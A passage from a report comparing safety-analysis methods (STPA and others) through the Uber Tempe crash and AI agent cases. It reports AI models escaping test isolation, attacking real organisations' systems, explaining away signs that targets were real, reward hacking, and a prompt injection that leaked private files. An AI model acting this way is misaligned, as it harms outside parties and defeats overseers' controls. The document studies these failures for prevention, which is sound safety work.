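The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Each change to the car had a reason, but nobody had the full-time job of checking how the changes affected each other. The braking pause relied on the operator, who no longer had a colleague in the car or the factory automatic braking as a backup.

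### What an analysis might have required of Uber

| Reconstructed constraint | Position before the crash | Who could have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| The car must avoid anything moving into its path, however the software classifies it | The design did not ensure this | Software designers |
| If a collision is likely, the car must warn the operator at once and brake to reduce the impact | The design deliberately did otherwise | Software designers and whoever approved the road tests |
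| Nobody may remove a safeguard until another one covers the same danger | The company had no adequate process for this | Head of operations |
| The operator must watch the road whenever the car relies on it | Uber had the rule but rarely checked | Supervisors, using the cabin camera |

An analyst using STPA in 2017 would very probably have identified the danger to people crossing the road away from marked crossings. Uber already knew about this danger, as its instructors used motorised dummies to train operators for such pedestrians, and operators said they encountered them routinely. Uber had included these pedestrians in the training course but not in the software's list of pedestrian goals, and an analyst who examined both the software and the operator would have had a good chance of noticing the omission.

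STPA would also have drawn attention to the braking pause, because the analyst asks what happens if each command comes too late. But Uber had chosen the pause, so its managers might have replied that the operator would cope. The analyst would then have needed to examine the operator as a controller. With no alert and only a second or so to act, the operator could help only if already watching the road, and the 18 phone violations were evidence that some operators were not.

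It is less certain that the analyst would have found the loss of an object's earlier positions. The analyst would have needed a software engineer to explain how prediction worked, and then to ask what happened when the classification kept changing. STPA's last step looks for such causes, but a hurried analyst could easily have written "the software misclassifies a pedestrian" and stopped there.

Published analyses of the crash that use Leveson's accident model start from the outcome, so they cannot show what a designer would have found. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) used the crash to compare methods of investigation. A version that the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, published in March 2019 includes a table of hazards from Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), the investigative counterpart of STPA. For road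 collisions, the researchers instead recommended combining AcciMap, which charts causes at every level from the equipment up to the government, with a map of the people and organisations at each level.

### Rules and standards for automated vehicles

Regulators could also have required a safety plan before the tests began. In 2017, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, published guidance on 12 areas of safety and invited developers to submit reports, but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB investigation, 16 developers had submitted reports, while California alone had issued 62 developers permits to run tests with an operator on board. Arizona did not require an application for such tests.

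The engineering association SAE had already issued guidelines in 2015 for testing prototypes on public roads, including how to train and oversee operators. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and assess them, and that Arizona require a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators before granting a permit.

Three standards published since the crash address parts of the problem. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but a vehicle function is inadequate for the situation, including harm from foreseeable misuse. It fits the Tempe crash closely, since the car reported no sensor or system failure. UL 4600 (first published in 2020) requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional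 than a full ISO standard.

A standard binds a company only if a law or contract requires it or the company adopts it. It may also not cover the company's stage of development. When UL 4600 was still a draft, the NTSB expected it to concentrate on finished vehicles and include little on testing prototypes, which was what Uber was doing.

### Sealed tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a failure that began with an unchecked assumption. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic runs these tests without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the model's underlying ability. The tests are therefore safe only if the model cannot reach real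 systems.

According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that provided the test environment, and neither company knew it. Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

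Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. They involved three organisations, and the earliest was in April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it must be in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better but warns that three uncontrolled incidents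 are not enough to establish this.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes an operational failure and two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Closing the open connection would fix only the operational failure. If models also explain away warning signs, testers cannot rely on them to notice when a connection has been left open.

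### What an analysis might have required of the tests

| Reconstructed constraint | Position before the incidents | Who could have enforced it | Anthropic's response by the end of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model without its usual safeguards must have no route to the internet unless the test needs one | The instructions stated this as a fact, and neither company verified it adequately | Irregular when setting up the test, Anthropic before starting it | It asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation |
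| If a route opens anyway, somebody or something must stop the run before the model reaches an outside system | Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed a sample afterwards | Whoever ran the test | In its own tests, a program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks partners for live monitoring |
| The model must act only against listed targets | The instructions set no limits on where to look | The authors of the instructions | It asks for the permitted targets and actions in every prompt |
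| The model must be able to complete the task inside the test environment | The checks did not ensure this | The people who built the test | It asks partners to confirm this before a run |

The first constraint falls between unwritten and unchecked, because the companies wrote down the right condition but as a description of the environment, not as a requirement that somebody had to verify. A designer can check any specification for this problem by marking every sentence that says what the system "has" or "does not have" and asking who would find out if it were false.

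Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim gives the model a reason to think a real system must be part of the exercise, whereas an instruction still applies if the connection is open. The model may ignore the instruction, so the blocking program has to work regardless.

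STPA would almost certainly have produced the first two constraints if the analyst had included real organisations among those the test could harm. An analyst could easily leave them out. Anthropic acknowledges that a test containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk, and an analyst who draws the system boundary around the fictional company has no reason to consider real organisations outside it. STECA's search for missing responsibilities would also have helped, because two companies shared the environment and each could assume that the other had isolated it.

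Anthropic had already applied a similar constraint elsewhere. A security programme that began in April led it to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, among other measures. It says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In this case, the company needed to review where the test models ran and which of those places the existing rule missed.

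The fourth constraint is harder to foresee. In two of the three incidents, the model started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Most people would regard an impossible test as a waste of time rather than a hazard. An analyst might have found the constraint by asking what the model would do if it could not complete its task, but none of the four standard questions about unsafe commands leads directly to that question.

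### Changes beyond closing the connection

Two other incidents show why a sealed environment is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access to it. The test could have limited the model's targets but could not have required isolation. In the other incident, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw that an ordinary check of the settings would not have detected. Anthropic has therefore moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asks partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision before an evaluation, to find weaknesses.

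Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

The company suspects that flaws in training contributed to the models' behaviour. Some training tasks let a model earn its reward by cheating. To study the effect, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did nothing as severe. This result makes the explanation plausible but does not show that the training flaws caused the July incidents.

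Anthropic already had a constraint against such tasks and a monitoring system that detected many of them. During a roughly month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various problems and put them back only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

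All of this information comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. At the end of August, the company had not finished its investigation, and an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was still being planned. The new measures are sensible responses to the known causes, but Anthropic had not yet published evidence of how often they would stop a similar incident.

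### How far to trust hindsight

The two tables list only eight constraints, all chosen because they turned out to matter, so they make both failures look easier to prevent than they were. An analyst at Uber in 2017 would probably have produced hundreds, including ones for children running out between parked cars and for loads falling off lorries. The company would then have had to decide which to act on first, without knowing which would prevent a death.

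Hindsight also affects how a constraint is worded. "The car must avoid anything moving into its path" is easy to write in advance but too general to expose the fault in the prediction software. "The software must keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes" would expose the fault, but few people would think of it before reading the accident report. An investigator who writes the specific version afterwards can easily credit a method with finding a fault that was actually learned from the accident.

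Facts that a company had recorded before the failure are better evidence that an analysis would have found the missing constraints. Uber had trained its staff to handle pedestrians away from crossings and had caught 18 operators using phones. Anthropic had blocked outgoing traffic on its own clusters. It is therefore reasonable to think that a competent analysis would have led to constraints covering pedestrians, operators and test isolation. The claim is much weaker for the constraints on classification changes and impossible tasks, because there is no comparable evidence for them.

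Looking only at failures creates another bias. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and other companies may have left out the same constraints without an accident. Two failures cannot show how often a missing constraint leads to harm, or how often companies have accidents despite carrying out an analysis.

An analysis written before a failure would remove much of the guesswork from the investigation. Mylius points out that CAST uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, so investigators could start quickly from an existing STPA. They could also look up what the designers had known. If the constraint was absent, the analysis had missed it. If it was listed but had no owner and no record of a check, the company would need to improve its supervision before paying for another analysis.

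## Studies comparing these methods with other ways of working

It is fairly easy to name a missing constraint after a failure, but harder to show that a structured method would have supplied it when a few experienced people with a whiteboard would not. Showing this requires a comparison, and most of the available comparisons come from aviation.

The comparisons measure different outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on another. A method can produce a longer list of hazards without finding more real ones. Designers can ignore a real hazard that a method finds. They can also change a design that was already safe enough, which leaves the accident rate unchanged.

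| Outcome | What a study has to do | What the studies described below provide |
|---|---|---|
| More hazards listed | Count the entries from each method | Several comparisons, mostly in STPA's favour |
| More valid hazards | Check the entries against an expert list or later incidents | A few comparisons, with conflicting results |
| Better designs | Compare designs made with and without the method | Reports of design changes, with no rival design |
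| Fewer accidents | Count accidents in systems built with and without it | Only judgements about past incidents |

### How the older methods look for hazards

Suppose a pump fills a tank with acid. A float switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and an alarm alerts an operator if the level keeps rising.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. For each one, the analyst lists the ways it can fail and traces the effects of each failure. For example, if the float switch in an acid tank sticks, the pump keeps running and the acid overflows. A version called FMECA also ranks the failures by how serious and how likely they are.

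In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from the overflow to the combinations of events that could cause it. Here the switch must stick and the operator must miss the alarm. If the switch sticks once in 1,000 fillings and the operator misses one alarm in ten, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 fillings, provided the two events are independent. STPA does not produce a figure like this, so an engineer who has to meet a numerical safety target still needs another method.

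In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a process. For "more flow", the team might ask what could make a pump deliver too much acid. STPA's four questions about unsafe commands work similarly, but apply to control instead of flow.

Now suppose the pump's software waits three seconds to confirm that the tank is full, and the company fits a faster pump. In those three seconds the new pump delivers enough acid to cause an overflow, even though no part has failed. An analyst who asks what happens if the stop command comes too late has a good chance of finding this. An FMEA probably won't reveal it unless somebody counts the delay as a failure.

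A diagram that the Flight Test Safety Committee (2019) presents, used to teach Leveson's approach, shows FMEA covering failures, including harmless ones, and STPA covering dangerous situations, including those where nothing has failed. All the methods overlap on dangerous failures. On this view, an FMEA will find some problems that an STPA leaves out, such as a worn pump that stops production without hurting anyone. But an STPA can include the pump if the analyst counts lost production as a loss, as the ferry example did with an interrupted service.

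### The FAA's evaluation of STPA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). In the evaluation, a group of about 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's civil aviation organisation and NASA learned STPA and tried it. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

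Participants applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the industry's standard safety process, and compared their findings with the conclusions of that process. They were shown the problems found in service only after this comparison, and neither they nor the original teams had known about them before. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the participants found safety-critical flaws that the professional teams had missed.

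Using later events as a check is a strength because it doesn't depend on whether the analysts like the method. But the report does not name the systems or count the flaws, so a reader cannot tell whether the participants found most of the problems or a few memorable ones. The participants were also re-examining finished work, and fresh analysts with a fault tree might have found some of the same flaws. The evaluation had no such group for comparison.

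The rest of the evidence comes from surveys. On every question, more than two thirds of respondents favoured STPA. All of them thought it was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice. They answered that question after the project's long discussions of the accidents, so hindsight probably made them rate STPA more favourably. Some had also missed part of those discussions.

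Early participants chose the survey questions before they had reviewed STPA, so the organisers are less likely to have tailored the questions. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors. About 70 other FAA staff gave similarly favourable answers after three earlier training classes. A few had doubts, including one who was unsure how an oversight body would use the method directly.

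The participants thought STPA could reduce the cost of safety assessments, but the report gives no cost figures for STPA or the standard process. The report does not represent FAA policy, and its May 2025 reissue added only an administrative code. FAA staff recommended next applying STPA to a suitable new project, with an expert guiding the team, and judging the results against the FAA's objectives.

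### Comparisons between separate teams

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 earlier evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. In a comparison that Thomas presented in 2020, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the same cooling system. None of the teams knew about the incidents that occurred after the real system went into operation. Only the STPA analysis identified the design flaws behind those incidents. These flaws included unsafe automatic behaviour in some conditions and unstated assumptions about the operators.

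All the teams in that study started from the same position, so a second look cannot explain the result. Differences in skill might still explain it, because the effects of a method are hard to separate from the skill of the team using it in a study of one system.

A 2017 study of an unmanned aircraft, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the US Air Force, has more detailed figures. One team used STPA, and another used functional hazard analysis (FHA), a standard method that examines how each of an aircraft's functions could fail. The researchers looked at nine ways in which several controllers can fail to coordinate. FHA did not cover five of them, which accounted for about 45% of the known dangerous scenarios. For the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. On those figures, FHA found about a quarter of the total:

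0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25

The 55% figure measures FHA against STPA's own results, so STPA could not miss anything, and a hazard found only by the FHA team would not have counted. A fairer comparison would merge the two lists, have independent experts remove invalid entries, and calculate each method's share of what remained.

Rolls-Royce's experience comes closer to showing an effect on a design. In 2014, STPA was tried on an engine control system that had passed its standard reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. The FAA had approved engine controls with the same intended functions on other aircraft without STPA. On two occasions, both engines of one of these aircraft later shut down unexpectedly. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the causes and eventual corrections matched those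 in the earlier analysis.

The Rolls-Royce case is better evidence than an explanation written after an accident, because the analysis came first. But somebody still had to judge that the causes matched, and a match is more likely when the list is long.

Boeing used STPA on a system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during flight tests. The company's chief pilot had asked how anyone could prove that they had thought of everything that might go wrong. STPA cannot prove that, but it found problems that led to software updates and new procedures, even though Boeing had already used the system in similar tests. The team members thought they would have missed these problems without STPA. They may be right, but no second team analysed the system without STPA for comparison.

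Nearly all the other summaries are favourable too. For instance, the defence company L3Harris reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. Most of the summaries come from presentations at workshops on STPA and its underlying accident model. A company that learned nothing from the method would have little reason to present there, so the number of positive reports overstates the strength of the evidence.

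### Four methods in one working day

The results were less favourable to STPA when people from the mining industry tried it. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods in three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine industry participants. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely controlled coal processing plant.

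Two of the methods, FMECA and hazard identification (HAZID), were traditional. In HAZID, a team lists unwanted events with their causes, consequences and the controls they require. The newer methods were STPA and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER). An analyst using SAfER considers the ways people might approach a task, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague or guessing, and decides whether the design should encourage, prevent or tolerate each one.

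Participants rated HAZID the most useful for identifying threats. SAfER came out best for judging the size of the impact and suggesting what to do next, and was the most effective overall. The researchers concluded that no method was sufficient alone.

For a driverless truck, for example, FMECA would direct attention to a failed brake, and STPA to a stop command that arrives too late. SAfER might reveal that workers enter the truck's area without permission because their colleagues always do. HAZID could identify all three problems if a participant thinks of them, which is probably why people find it useful for a broad first pass.

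The timetable may have affected the ratings. Each method had 75 minutes, with HAZID first, when everybody was fresh, and STPA last. By then, participants had already discussed the same case three times, so there was less left to find with STPA. Changing the order from one workshop to the next would have reduced this problem. Mining staff also commonly use methods like HAZID already, whereas 75 minutes is very little time to learn STPA and apply it to a mine.

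The ratings record participants' opinions of the methods, so they don't establish that HAZID found more valid hazards. The FAA survey doesn't establish this for STPA either. Together, they suggest that specialists who have had time to learn STPA think much more highly of it than people who are introduced to it in a single afternoon.

The researchers suggest combining parts of the methods. Teams would begin with the interaction diagram that STPA requires, use HAZID for an existing system or an FMECA based on STPA for a new one, and add a refined version of SAfER. This would take less time than several full analyses, but the combination still needs its own trial.

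### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers can test whether a method finds valid hazards by comparing an analyst's list with a reference list prepared by experts. A hit is a real risk that the analyst lists. A false alarm is an entry that the experts do not consider a real risk.

- Hit rate = hits ÷ all real risks
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all the candidates that are not real risks

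Suppose there are 100 candidate risks, of which experts consider 40 real. Two invented analysts then produce these results:

| | Cautious analyst | Generous analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 30 | 70 |
| Hits | 24 | 34 |
| Real risks missed | 16 | 6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 36 |
| Hit rate | 24/40 = 60% | 34/40 = 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 6/60 = 10% | 36/60 = 60% |

The generous analyst finds ten more real risks, but more than half of the list is wrong. Researchers sometimes combine the results in a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

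MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of real risks missed, and TN the number of candidates the analyst correctly left out. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The cautious analyst scores 0.53 and the generous one 0.27.

The score weights missed risks and false alarms equally, which is often wrong for safety. If a missed risk could kill somebody and a false alarm takes an hour to check, a company should prefer the analyst who flags more possible risks.

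In a study published in *Ergonomics*, Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with EAST-BL, which McLean's team used on MILTON, and Net-HARMS, a newer method for identifying risks in individual tasks and risks that arise when tasks affect one another. Three groups of participants took part on two occasions. The researchers measured validity, meaning agreement with a reference analysis, and reliability, meaning whether people produced the same results the second time.

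All three methods had weak to moderate validity and reliability, with no statistically significant differences between them, although people using STPA listed the most risks. No group worked without a method, so the result does not show whether people would do better without one.

*Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (2021) also found weak to moderate MCC scores for that method. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals performed poorly, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses.

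Pooling several people's lists can help. If three people are each as accurate as the cautious analyst in the table and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss a real risk is 0.4³, or about 6%, so their combined list contains about 94% of the real risks. The false-alarm rate also rises, to about 27%, but the MCC increases from 0.53 to roughly 0.65. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. It is still a good reason to have several people work separately and then merge their lists, instead of reviewing one person's list as the MILTON team did.

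The scores also depend on the reference list. Two of the validation study's authors prepared the expert analysis for Net-HARMS, and other specialists reviewed it. According to the study, some of the false alarms may be credible risks. If so, participants lost marks for identifying risks that the experts had missed.

These results seem to conflict with the FAA report. According to the report, the Rolls-Royce engine control was later used to test whether different practitioners would get the same results with STPA, and those with standard training consistently found the flaws. The two findings can both be true, because a practitioner can find a few serious flaws every time and still produce a list that differs from an expert's in many smaller entries. Consistently finding the serious flaws matters more to a designer, but the engine test used a single system, so it would be risky to assume the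 same consistency elsewhere.

Researchers who use these methods acknowledge the lack of evidence. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, by Salmon and colleagues, lists poor evidence of reliability and validity among the field's long-standing problems, along with a gap between research and practice.

### Google's pilot and the counting of incidents

Software services fail much more often than aircraft crash, so they offer a better test of whether an analysis prevents incidents. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Ben Treynor Sloss and Tim Falzone of Google write that the company's engineers usually looked for potential failures by tracing the dependencies between services, setting a reliability target for each component, and searching reports on past outages for patterns. This approach is more disciplined than most ad hoc design, but it generalises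 from outages that have already happened.

Google used STPA to analyse the reliability of its services in a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part time for five months. Falzone and Thomas concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done at the start.

If "part time" meant half of each engineer's week, the analysis took about five months of one person's work, which would be very little work to prevent four major incidents. But the figure of four is a judgement made afterwards, and it assumes that engineers would have found the defects without hindsight, that managers would have paid for the repairs, and that the repairs would have worked. If, for illustration, the chances of these were 80%, 70% and 90%, the chance of all three would be about 50%, and the expected number of prevented incidents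 would fall from four to two, which would still be a good result for that amount of work.

The pilot also doesn't show what two good engineers would have achieved by spending the same five months on outage reports. Google evidently found the results convincing. It has taught STPA to its engineers since 2021, using its own material for pure software, and says that it is increasingly successful at finding problems before they cause outages. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, staff discuss making the method more practical for commercial software.

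A company with many services could test STPA's effect on incidents directly. It could choose 20 of 40 similar services at random for STPA, and give the engineers of the other 20 the same number of hours to look for problems in their usual way. If each group would normally have about 100 outages a year, a fall to 67 in the STPA group would be fairly hard to attribute to chance. An aircraft manufacturer could not run this trial, because serious accidents are too rare to show a difference in a reasonable time.

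None of the comparisons above involved an AI agent. A developer with many agents in use could adapt the trial by counting harmful actions that somebody had to reverse. It would have to define which actions count before the trial began, because a team that has just listed a hundred hazards will probably notice more harmful actions.

### Time, expertise and reluctance to look

People may not use these methods even if they believe the evidence. Hong and colleagues write that software developers seldom carry out this kind of analysis because it takes a lot of work and depends heavily on experienced safety engineers.

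The amount of work these analyses take varies widely. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation published by PSAS, MIT's centre for these methods, describes a small analysis of a programme that collected training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 person-hours in total. They considered the result accurate but not exhaustive. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) describes a much larger analysis, which covered electric aircraft that take off vertically and the pilots, landing sites, air traffic services and regulators they would need in Britain. It produced so many unsafe control actions and requirements that the researchers had to extend the method to manage them.

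Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, and that becoming one usually takes years of experience on large projects. They say that reading about the method or attending workshops is not enough, and recommend learning it on real projects alongside an expert. They warn that success is limited without an expert. The favourable results from aviation may therefore not carry over to a small AI company whose developers have only read the handbook.

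O'Neil trains STPA teams, and Bye leads human factors work at Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railways. O'Neil and Bye (2024) describe common mistakes in drawing a control structure. People tend to map the steps of a process instead of showing who controls what. They also overlook different modes of operation and changes over time. Choosing how much detail to include takes judgement too. O'Neil and Bye regard STPA as a complement to systems engineering, human factors and a good safety culture.

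They also observe that findings often seem obvious once pointed out. This makes it hard to convince managers of the method's value, because they may read the results and feel that the company already knew them.

Some companies may prefer not to use a method that reveals more hazards. The regulators in the FAA project said that a manufacturer has little reason to report hazards that only a new method reveals, because reporting them could lengthen certification and bring scrutiny that its competitors avoid. L3Harris found its managers reluctant to change while the government had no rules or guidance on STPA. Participants in the FAA project proposed pilot projects in which manufacturers would openly use STPA and discuss the results with the authorities, and some wanted regulators to require STPA.

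## How the methods differ and where they stop

A company willing to look for hazards still has to choose a method. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues analysed is simple enough to show why the choice matters. The agent moves a meeting with Bob from noon to three o'clock to make room for its user's private medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in its email.

The table below applies four methods to this case. The comparison is illustrative, since Doshi and colleagues used only STPA. Each row gives the constraint an analyst would probably reach first.

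| Method | What the analyst starts from | What stands out | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWA | The calendar's purposes and values | Somebody must decide which event gives way, but the calendar stores times and titles, not importance | Someone who knows how much each event matters must choose which one moves |
| EAST-BL | Messages between the user, the agent and Bob | If the new time doesn't reach Bob, he waits in a meeting room at noon | Every attendee must know the new time before the old one arrives |
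| STPA | Losses, and the commands that could cause them | An email can tell Bob about the appointment | No email may give its recipient private details of an event they are not attending |
| FRAM | Everyday activities and how they vary | The user writes a frank title and says yes in a hurry, and the agent adds a friendly explanation | A yes to a new time must not count as permission to share the reason |

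All four methods have the analyst consider the work's purpose or the harm it could do, and what passes between people and software. None of the constraints depends on a tool breaking. Doshi and colleagues mention a similar case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Injected instructions (text an outsider plants where an agent will read it) led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Both actions were normal uses of its tools.

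The methods differ more in what they miss. An analyst using EAST-BL looks for missing messages, and so misses the leak, where the email arrives but contains too much. Drawing the network does show that the agent can write to Bob but has no tool for reading his reply. Bob therefore can't tell the agent that three o'clock is impossible unless the calendar records his answer.

A CWA map would list privacy among the values and email among the resources, so an analyst could see that email threatens privacy. But the map has no sequence of events, so it would not show that the danger comes just after the agent moves a meeting.

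STPA is the most direct way to find the leak, but its weak point is the list of losses. If nobody counts Bob's wasted hour as a loss, the later steps are unlikely to add it. An analyst who checks commands one at a time may also overlook a user who has approved two hundred harmless changes and no longer reads the requests. FRAM is good for finding habits like that, but it has no natural way to represent an outsider who hides instructions in a meeting invitation.

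These differences are tendencies. A skilled analyst could probably reach any of the four constraints with any of the methods, and another analyst might fill in the table differently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the coding-agent study, treats such variation as normal for these methods, which let others inspect an analyst's judgements but do not remove them.

The researchers found the methods most useful together. They suggest starting with STECA, then using STPA and finally FRAM, so that each analysis can draw on the one before. However, they ran their own analyses in parallel and have not tested this order. For something as small as a calendar agent, it may be enough to use STPA to check what happens if a message never arrives, then borrow one question from STECA (who knows enough to make this decision?) and one from FRAM (what happens on a busy day?).

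### When the work is not fixed

The comparison was possible because the calendar agent does one job. A general assistant might rearrange a diary and then write a contract, so an analyst cannot list all its tasks or everyone it affects. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, cites Leveson's view that software causes the most serious problems when nobody knows what it should do, or even what it must not do. Dobbe thinks this describes large language models and calls them unsafe by design.

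Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting, so a model on its own cannot meaningfully be called safe. Making the model more general makes the problem worse. The strength of steel limits what engineers can build from it, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the result, which Leveson calls the curse of flexibility.

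The best reply is to accept much of this and analyse each deployment instead of the model. The same language model can run a calendar agent with three tools and a coding agent with access to a company's training systems, but these are two systems with different losses, and an analyst can study each. Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with one task for this reason. Dobbe's argument is therefore convincing against certifying a model as safe for every use, but weaker against analysing a particular product with known tools and users. Even so, Dobbe would prefer simpler models, or no AI at all, in many safety-critical settings.

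Analysing each deployment separately sacrifices generality. The model's developer cannot do one analysis for everybody, so the work falls on customers, including small firms with no safety engineer. A hospital and an airline working separately may both miss a fault in the model they share. Users who want one general-purpose assistant also have to use several narrow ones instead.

CWA helps a little when tasks are unpredictable but the setting is known. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues point out that a map of the work domain does not depend on particular events, so it remains useful when people have to work out new goals. For example, if a flood closes the office and the agent has to move forty meetings, the calendar's purposes and values stay the same.

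The method helps much less when the system could be used in any setting, because the analyst has no definite purposes to put at the top of the map. The developer of a general assistant can still write coarse constraints on its tools, such as requiring confirmation before any irreversible deletion. That rule would work for both calendars and code, but it would not keep a medical appointment private.

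### When training cannot guarantee a constraint

A programmer can write a rule into ordinary software and expect the software to follow it, whereas training a model only makes bad outputs less likely. Dobbe explains in the 2022 chapter that the score used to guide training combines many dangerous situations into one number without spelling any of them out. Dobbe called building constraints into training "notoriously hard" and said that no workable method existed at scale. Models have since become much better at following instructions, but in the guardrail study, even GPT-5 sometimes broke rules that software could have enforced.

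The usual reply is to accept an unreliable model and enforce the constraint outside it, as the calendar's policy engine would. In Dobbe's example, AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights can remain safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots know how to respond to sudden changes.

Designers can also restrict where a model operates. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automation could not identify the crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers disengage for long periods. Dobbe suggests either making such predictable situations detectable or limiting the vision system to situations where its mistakes cannot create a hazard. For example, software could use a map to prevent Autopilot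 from starting on any road with crossing traffic. This would work even if the vision system never learned to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

Outside enforcement fails when a constraint depends on meaning. Applying the constraint in the CWA row of the table requires knowing how much each event matters. Software cannot reliably infer this from the title "Catch-up with Bob", which could refer to a friendly chat or the last chance to keep a client.

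One way around the problem is to control who decides. Software can't determine whether the meeting is important, but it can require the user to choose which event to move, though this takes some of the user's attention.

Another is to have a second model judge the meaning, which lowers the risk without removing it. Doshi and colleagues warn that a persistent attacker may need only one success. Suppose the second model misses one harmful email in 100, and an attacker can try 100 independent variations. The chance that at least one gets through is

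1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better. If neither approach is good enough, the agent should have less authority. For example, it could draft emails for the user to send. Doshi and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes settings, an agent should have very limited autonomy or not be used at all.

### When the system has ends of its own

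An AI with its own goals may treat the control structure as an obstacle, and only some of the methods give the analyst a way to describe this.

FRAM does not account for deliberate misbehaviour by an AI, because it treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best. EAST-BL does not distinguish a message that the AI deliberately withholds from one that got lost, and it does not represent false messages. The first three parts of CWA do not specify who does the work, so they can show what a hostile machine could reach but not its goals. WDA-BN, which extends the CWA map, does better because the analyst can suppose that the machine neglects one of the system's values.

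STPA can represent the problem most fully, because the analyst asks how each controller's process model could be wrong. Barrett and colleagues list several ways in which people could be wrong about an AI. Applied to the calendar agent, they might look like this:

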